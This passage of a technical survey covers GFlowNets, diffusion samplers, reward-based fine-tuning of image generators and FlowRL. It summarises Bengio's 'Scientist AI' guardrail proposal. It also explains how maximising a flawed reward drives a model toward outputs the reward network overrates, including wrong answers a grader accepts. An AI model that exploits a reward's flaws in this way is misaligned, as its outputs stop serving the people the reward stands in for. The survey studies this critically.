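The reward may be random, as when a laboratory measurement is noisy. An ordinary GFlowNet then samples in proportion to exp(average of log R), which penalises variation in a way the user did not choose. *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaces each flow with a distribution, which the network represents by its quantiles. The user can then decide how much weight to give bad outcomes.

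Suppose one action has a flow of 10 with probability 95 per cent and 0.1 otherwise, while another always has a flow of 8. A policy that uses average flows values the first action at 9.5 and picks it 54 per cent of the time. A risk-averse policy might instead average only the worst tenth of outcomes, which gives the first action a value of 5.05, and pick it 39 per cent of the time. ("Risk" here means the chance of a very low reward, not a model's average loss.) In a test on grids with hazardous regions, the policy that used the worst tenth entered those regions least often and still found all the safe high-reward areas. This approach helps only with harms that the reward function reflects.

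The result of a step can also be random, as when a chemist tries to make one protein and gets a variant. In *Stochastic Generative Flow Networks*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give a small example in which an ordinary GFlowNet samples two objects with probabilities 5/12 and 7/12 instead of the correct 1/3 and 2/3. Their method separates each step into the sampler's choice and the environment's response, and trains a second network to predict the response. On a task of designing antimicrobial peptides in which one step in ten was random, the method found an average of 19.5 distinct high-scoring groups, compared with 3.0 for an ordinary GFlowNet.

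Sometimes, however, proportional sampling is impossible. If the only available action leads with equal probability to an object with reward 1 or an object with reward 2, no policy can produce them in the ratio 1 to 2. Jiralerspong, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player zero-sum games*, point out that the constraints of stochastic GFlowNets have no solution in such environments. They propose choosing each action in proportion to the expected reward that follows it, which some policy can always do.

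### The problem of scale

The main objection to GFlowNets is that most of these successes come from fairly small problems. A problem can be small in this sense even if the number of possible objects is huge. There are 2¹²⁰ strings of 120 bits, but a GFlowNet builds each one in at most 120 steps, with a simple choice at every step. Longer trajectories are harder to train on. In the graph experiments, some ran to about 400 steps, and a graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory could hold only about 250 of them at once. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by training on randomly chosen single steps and adding a hand-designed score for partial solutions. That worked because the size of a half-built independent set is an obvious score for it, but there may be no obvious score for a half-built molecule or argument.

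The evidence is also weaker for larger problems. Zhang, Pan and colleagues could compare the learned distribution with the true one on grids of up to 160,000 cells, but with 120-bit strings they could only count how many high-reward regions the sampler had found. Results on large problems show that GFlowNets find varied, good objects, but they seldom show that GFlowNets produce these objects in the right proportions.

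*Particle GFlowNets* (2026) describes GFlowNets as "often notoriously difficult to train" and treats this as the central obstacle to wider use. Its method reduces the number of network evaluations per update as trajectories lengthen, which addresses the heavy computation seen in the graph experiments. *Partial GFlowNet* (2026) divides large spaces into parts to speed up training. *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) starts from a different problem, which is that infinitely many pairs of policies satisfy trajectory balance and it is unclear which to prefer. It reports that a mixture explores better, without the computation needed to train additional independent models.

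These are improvements to the method more than demonstrations at scale. The best evidence that GFlowNets can scale is probably *FlowRL*, in which Zhu and colleagues used a GFlowNet objective to train language models to reason. A language model pretrained on a vast amount of text already proposes sensible answers, so the objective only has to adjust their probabilities. This suggests that GFlowNets can scale when pretraining has greatly reduced the need to explore, but it is weaker evidence about problems where the sampler starts from scratch.

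### Bengio's argument for a Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, Zhang's PhD supervisor, sees a use for this kind of inference in AI safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio co-authored without Zhang, argues that developers should not build highly capable systems that pursue goals in the world. It proposes instead a "Scientist AI" that would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities. Such a system could advance research, or act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another system's proposed action would cause harm.

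GFlowNets are one possible tool for this, though the proposal does not depend on them. By Bayes' rule,

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) · P(data | theory).

The right-hand side is a score that a computer can evaluate for one theory at a time but cannot sum over all theories. A model can also build a theory piece by piece, so sampling theories in proportion to this score is the kind of problem GFlowNets address.

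The safety benefit would come from considering more than one theory. Suppose two theories fit the evidence, with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, and a proposed action is harmless under the first and disastrous under the second. A system that kept only the more probable theory would classify the action as safe, while one that sampled theories in proportion to their probability would report a 10 per cent chance of disaster. A cautious operator would then reject the action.

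The argument is attractive but depends on GFlowNets working well on theories about the real world, which are far larger than the objects in Zhang's experiments. The evidence for GFlowNets is weakest at that scale. A sampler that had never found the second theory would report no danger, and its operators might have no way to tell that it had missed the theory.

A system trained as a GFlowNet can still be an agent, depending on what its developers let its actions do. In most of Zhang's papers, the "actions" only add pieces to an object, which fits Bengio's idea of a system that thinks without acting. But Jiralerspong and colleagues trained flow networks to play Connect-4 against themselves, and these networks found over 80 per cent of the optimal moves and beat the game-playing system AlphaZero in tournaments.

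## Diffusion models for sampling and for fine-tuning to a reward

Most of Zhang's GFlowNets build discrete objects, but Zhang has also applied the same mathematics to diffusion models, which move through continuous space. This work covers two tasks. In sampling, researchers have a reward function but no data, and train a diffusion model from scratch to find the high-reward regions. In fine-tuning, they adjust a trained model, usually an image generator, so that its outputs score higher.

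### Sampling without data

A chemist may be able to compute the energy E(x) of any arrangement of a molecule's atoms and want to see typical arrangements. These have probability density R(x)/Z, where R(x) = exp(−E(x)) and Z is unknown. With no real examples to add noise to, the model has to generate its own trajectories by repeating the step

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h·f(xₙ, n) + √h·σ·ε,

where f is a neural network that sets the direction, h is the step size, and σ scales the random noise ε.

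Two earlier methods, the Path Integral Sampler (PIS) and the Denoising Diffusion Sampler (DDS), run a complete trajectory and compute R only at the end. A single score then has to guide the changes to perhaps 100 steps, which makes training noisy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Generative Flow Samplers* (DGFS), train on parts of a trajectory instead. They add a second network, Fₙ(x), which estimates how much of the final reward flows through the point x at step n. If this flow and the forward policy are both correct, every segment from step m to step n satisfies

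Fₘ(xₘ) · P_F(xₘ₊₁|xₘ) · … · P_F(xₙ|xₙ₋₁) = Fₙ(xₙ) · P_B(xₘ|xₘ₊₁) · … · P_B(xₙ₋₁|xₙ).

When a segment covers the whole trajectory, this is trajectory balance. DGFS uses a weighted average of the same kind of loss over segments of all lengths.

An untrained flow network would be a poor guide, so DGFS starts from a rough guess:

log Fₙ(x) = (1 − n/N) · log pₙ(x) + (n/N) · log R(x) + a learned correction.

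Here N is the number of steps and pₙ is the distribution that noise alone would produce by step n. The guess relies more on the reward as the trajectory goes on, so intermediate points receive a training signal before the trajectory ends. DGFS also gives f the gradient of log R as an input, which points in the direction where the reward rises fastest.

Zhang and colleagues compared samplers by using them to estimate log Z. The estimate averages, over many trajectories, the ratio of the target's probability for a path to the sampler's. It tends to be too low if the sampler misses a cluster of likely points. The average errors were:

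| Target (dimensions) | DGFS | PIS | DDS | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine separate clusters (2) | 0.019 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| Funnel (10) | 0.274 | 0.305 | 0.416 | 0.002 |
| Manywell (32) | 0.904 | 1.391 | 1.154 | 0.032 |
| Hidden variables of an image model (30) | 0.180 | 2.049 | 1.740 | no result |
| Cox process, a model of tree positions (1,600) | 8.974 | 11.28 | no result | 0.19 |

DGFS had the smallest error of the three diffusion samplers on every target. FAB, which uses a different kind of network and stores past samples for reuse, had far smaller errors wherever the team had a result for it. The errors are logarithmic, so an error of 0.904 means the estimate of Z is wrong by a factor of about 2.5, and 8.974 means a factor of nearly 8,000.

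A later benchmark casts serious doubt on these results. In *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers*, Sendera, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested DGFS under the label "FL-SubTB + LP" and could not reproduce the published results with either the released code or their own implementation. The DGFS team confirmed that its code did not reproduce them, but could not explain why or supply a working version. Yoshua Bengio co-authored both papers, so the criticism did not come from a rival group.

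Sendera and colleagues also object that the DGFS paper compared its method, which uses the reward's gradient, with a trajectory-balance sampler that does not. On a target with 25 clusters, without the gradient, trajectory balance had an error of 1.18 and the partial-trajectory objective had an error of 1.13. With the gradient, the error fell to 0.21 both for the partial-trajectory objective and for trajectory balance with some added exploration. Most of the improvement on this target therefore came from the gradient, which PIS already used.

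Partial trajectories may still help on large problems. On the benchmark's 512-dimensional version of Manywell, the partial-trajectory method had an error of 198, against 259 for trajectory balance with the gradient. But at 128 dimensions it was slightly worse (48.9 against 46.4), and each update takes longer. Sendera and colleagues conclude that it has no consistent advantage. The Cox results are hard to interpret because researchers have used two reference values for log Z, 501.8 and 512.6, which differ by more than DGFS's reported error.

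Sendera and colleagues got better results by improving exploration. They took points that the sampler had found, moved them towards higher reward with a short MCMC run, stored the results and trained on trajectories leading to them. On 32-dimensional Manywell, this reduced the error of one estimate of log Z from 2.68 to 0.19. *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) argues that this search depends too heavily on the sampler, because it keeps restarting from the sampler's own points. Its method runs longer MCMC searches and adds a bonus for regions where the sampler is uncertain.

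### Fine-tuning image generators

Researchers often call fine-tuning to a reward "alignment", and Zhang's image papers use the word this way whether or not the reward function captures what people want. The reward is usually a neural network trained on human judgements of images. Aesthetic Score, for example, predicts how attractive people would find an image, and HPSv2 predicts which images they would prefer for a given prompt.

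Suppose an image generator can produce three images for a prompt: an ordinary photograph, a better one, and a garish pattern that the reward network overrates. The columns after the reward show how often each image would appear under different objectives:

| Image | Original model | Reward R | Maximise R | Sample by R | Sample by R × original | Sample by R⁵ × original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
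| Ordinary photograph | 60% | 1 | 0% | 8% | 43% | 0.5% |
| Better photograph | 39.9% | 2 | 0% | 15% | 57% | 11% |
| Garish pattern | 0.1% | 10 | 100% | 77% | 0.7% | 88% |

As with the program that memorised a test suite's outputs, maximising the reward produces only the pattern, and sampling in proportion to the reward still produces it most of the time. Multiplying the reward by the original model's probability helps much more, because the original model rarely produces the pattern. The pattern still becomes seven times as common as it was before fine-tuning, and raising the reward to the fifth power makes it dominant again. Proportional sampling therefore still favours a reward's flaws, and the damage depends on how strongly the developer weights the reward.

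Methods that directly maximise an image reward produce less varied images in practice. Two of them, ReFL and DRaFT, backpropagate the reward's gradient through the last denoising steps. They raise the Aesthetic Score quickly, but a model that scores near 9 has usually stopped producing images like those it made before fine-tuning.

Zhang has co-written three papers on alternatives. *Improving GFlowNets for Text-to-Image Diffusion Alignment* (2024), of which Zhang is the first author, aims for probabilities proportional to R^β. With denoising as the forward policy and noising as the backward policy, it requires each step to satisfy

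F(xₜ) · P_F(xₜ₊₁|xₜ) = F(xₜ₊₁) · P_B(xₜ|xₜ₊₁).

This needs only the reward's value, so it also works when the reward function has no usable gradient. The target does not depend on the original model, as in the "Sample by R" column. Fine-tuning starts from that model, and the released code penalises large changes from one update to the next, but many small changes could still add up to a large departure from it.

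Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, changed both features. Their method, ∇-GFlowNet, aims for R^β multiplied by the original model's probability and uses the reward's gradient. They take the logarithm of the step condition and differentiate it with respect to the image xₜ₊₁. The original model satisfies a similar condition with the same P_B, so subtracting one from the other leaves

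∇log P_F(xₜ₊₁|xₜ) − ∇log P_original(xₜ₊₁|xₜ) = ∇log F̃(xₜ₊₁),

where F̃ is the ratio of the two models' flows. Fine-tuning should therefore change each denoising step in the direction that leads to more reward later. To find that direction, ∇-GFlowNet predicts the finished image from the noisy one, takes the reward's gradient there and adds a learned correction.

The third method, VGG-Flow, is for flow matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3. These turn noise into an image by following a velocity v(x, t), with no randomness after the starting point. ∇-GFlowNet needs random steps, so it does not apply. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment*, instead minimise the average of

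(λ/2) · ∫‖v − v_original‖² dt − r(x₁),

where x₁ is the finished image, r is its raw score and λ sets the price of departing from the original velocity. Let V(x, t) be the lowest remaining cost from point x at time t. Control theory then gives the best change in velocity as −∇V/λ. A second network learns ∇V, again starting from the reward's gradient at a predicted finished image.

VGG-Flow's objective only approximates sampling in proportion to exp(r/λ) times the original probability. Suppose the original model produces numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 by leaving each starting point where it is, the reward r is −x²/2, and λ = 1. Proportional sampling would give a variance of 1/2. Under VGG-Flow's objective, the best solution is to move every point halfway to zero, which leaves less variety, with a variance of 1/4. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is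 good only when λ is relatively small, which is also when the penalty for leaving the original model is weakest.

The two later papers tested their methods on Aesthetic Score with animal prompts. The diversity score measures how much images for the same prompt differ. FID measures how far the generated images are from the original model's images, so lower is better. Even the original model has an FID above zero because the metric compares finite sets of images.

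| Model | Reward | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 5.83 | 35.9 | 216 |
| with a variant of DRaFT | 10.21 | 6.4 | 1,854 |
| with the 2024 GFlowNet method | 7.73 | 15.9 | 595 |
| with ∇-GFlowNet | 7.90 | 29.7 | 317 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, original | 5.99 | 23.1 | 212 |
| with ReFL | 10.00 | 5.6 | 1,338 |
| with VGG-Flow | 8.24 | 22.1 | 375 |

The table shows that VGG-Flow and ∇-GFlowNet both raised reward substantially while keeping most of the original variety. It doesn't show which method is better, because the fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 200 updates and those of Stable Diffusion 3 had 400, and the teams measured diversity on batches of different sizes.

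Liu and colleagues also tested a version of ∇-GFlowNet with the same target but without the gradient. This version scored worse than ∇-GFlowNet on all three measures, with a reward of 7.20, a diversity of 19.4 and an FID of 1,065, although its FID varied widely between runs. The gradient therefore seems to account for much of the improvement over the 2024 method.

The advantage was smaller on other rewards. On HPSv2, ∇-GFlowNet had a reward of 0.353 and a diversity of 24.4, compared with 0.375 and 21.1 for the DRaFT variant. The 2024 method kept more diversity, 32.5, but its reward of 0.252 was barely above the original model's 0.238. VGG-Flow matched ReFL's reward on HPSv2 and had a diversity of 18.4, compared with ReFL's 14.1. On PickScore, a third reward, VGG-Flow again matched ReFL's reward, and its images were more varied but slightly further from the original model's.

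Measured in updates, ∇-GFlowNet trained faster than the methods that don't use the reward's gradient, and VGG-Flow gained reward about as fast as ReFL and DRaFT. Computing the gradient requires a backward pass through the reward network, so fewer updates may not mean proportionally less computing time. VGG-Flow does avoid the backward pass through the image generator that Adjoint Matching, an earlier control-based method, needs for every time step.

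A reward's gradient shows which small changes to an image would most affect the reward network's output, so using it brings a risk that recalls Zhang's early work on attacks. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026) steer generation with a reward instead of fine-tuning the model, and they warn in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* that the adversarial nature of this guidance can produce artifacts. ∇-GFlowNet averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the predicted image, and VGG-Flow limits unusually large gradients. Both make training more stable, but neither corrects a reward network that consistently gives the wrong images higher scores.

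Liu and colleagues write that better alignment of these models contributes to "more trustworthy and controllable AI systems". Their experiments support the narrower claim that VGG-Flow raises a chosen score with less loss of variety. The score comes from the same network that guided the fine-tuning, so a higher score does not establish that people would prefer the new images.

### FlowRL and reasoning in language models

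*FlowRL*, of which Zhang is the third author, applies reward matching to language models. A model writes an answer y to a question x from left to right, so each answer has only one route and the backward probabilities in trajectory balance are all 1. Zhu and colleagues aim for probabilities proportional to exp(βr) times the original model's probability, the same form of target as ∇-GFlowNet's. Their loss is

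w · [log Z(x) + (1/|y|) · log π(y|x) − βr̂ − (1/|y|) · log π_original(y|x)]²,

where π is the model in training, |y| is the answer's length and a small network learns log Z(x). The score r̂ is the answer's reward minus the average for a group of eight answers to the same question, divided by the group's standard deviation. The weight w corrects for answers that came from a slightly older version of the model.

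Zhu and colleagues divide by length because answers can run to about 8,000 tokens, and summing that many log-probabilities made training unstable. This changes the target, however. A model with zero loss would satisfy

π(y|x) = π_original(y|x) · exp(|y| · (βr̂ − log Z(x))),

so the reward has more influence on long answers than on short ones. FlowRL therefore matches the reward distribution less exactly than its description suggests.

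The experiments compared FlowRL with three reward-maximising methods. The average accuracy on six mathematics tests, in per cent, was:

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5 | 27.1 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 |

All three rival methods beat FlowRL on the AMC 2023 competition problems with the smaller model, by as much as 12 points, and PPO beat it on AIME 2024 with the larger one. FlowRL led on all three programming benchmarks, scoring 37.4 per cent on LiveCodeBench, for example, compared with PPO's 35.1. Its solutions to AIME problems scored nearly twice as high as PPO's for variety, as graded by a language model. Without the weight w, the smaller model's average fell to 26.7 per cent, below all three rivals.

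The extra variety is almost entirely among answers that the grader accepts. The experiments used β = 15, and if half the answers in a group are correct, r̂ is 1 for those and −1 for the rest. Even without the effect of length, the reward then favours a correct answer over a wrong one by a factor of exp(30), or about ten trillion. FlowRL favours a wrong answer just as strongly if the grader accepts it.

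### Diffusion language models

Zhang has also worked with Cai Zhou of MIT on language models that generate text by diffusion, and is a joint first author of *Next Semantic Scale Prediction via Hierarchical Diffusion Language Models* (2025). In their later paper, Zhou and colleagues combine words with continuous vectors and report a perplexity more than 35 per cent lower than that of similar-sized baselines on two standard text collections. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Text generated in eight denoising steps also had a lower perplexity, as scored by another model, than text that a word-only diffusion model generated in 256 steps. However, the vectors come from a separately trained language model, so part of the improvement may reflect what that model had already learned.
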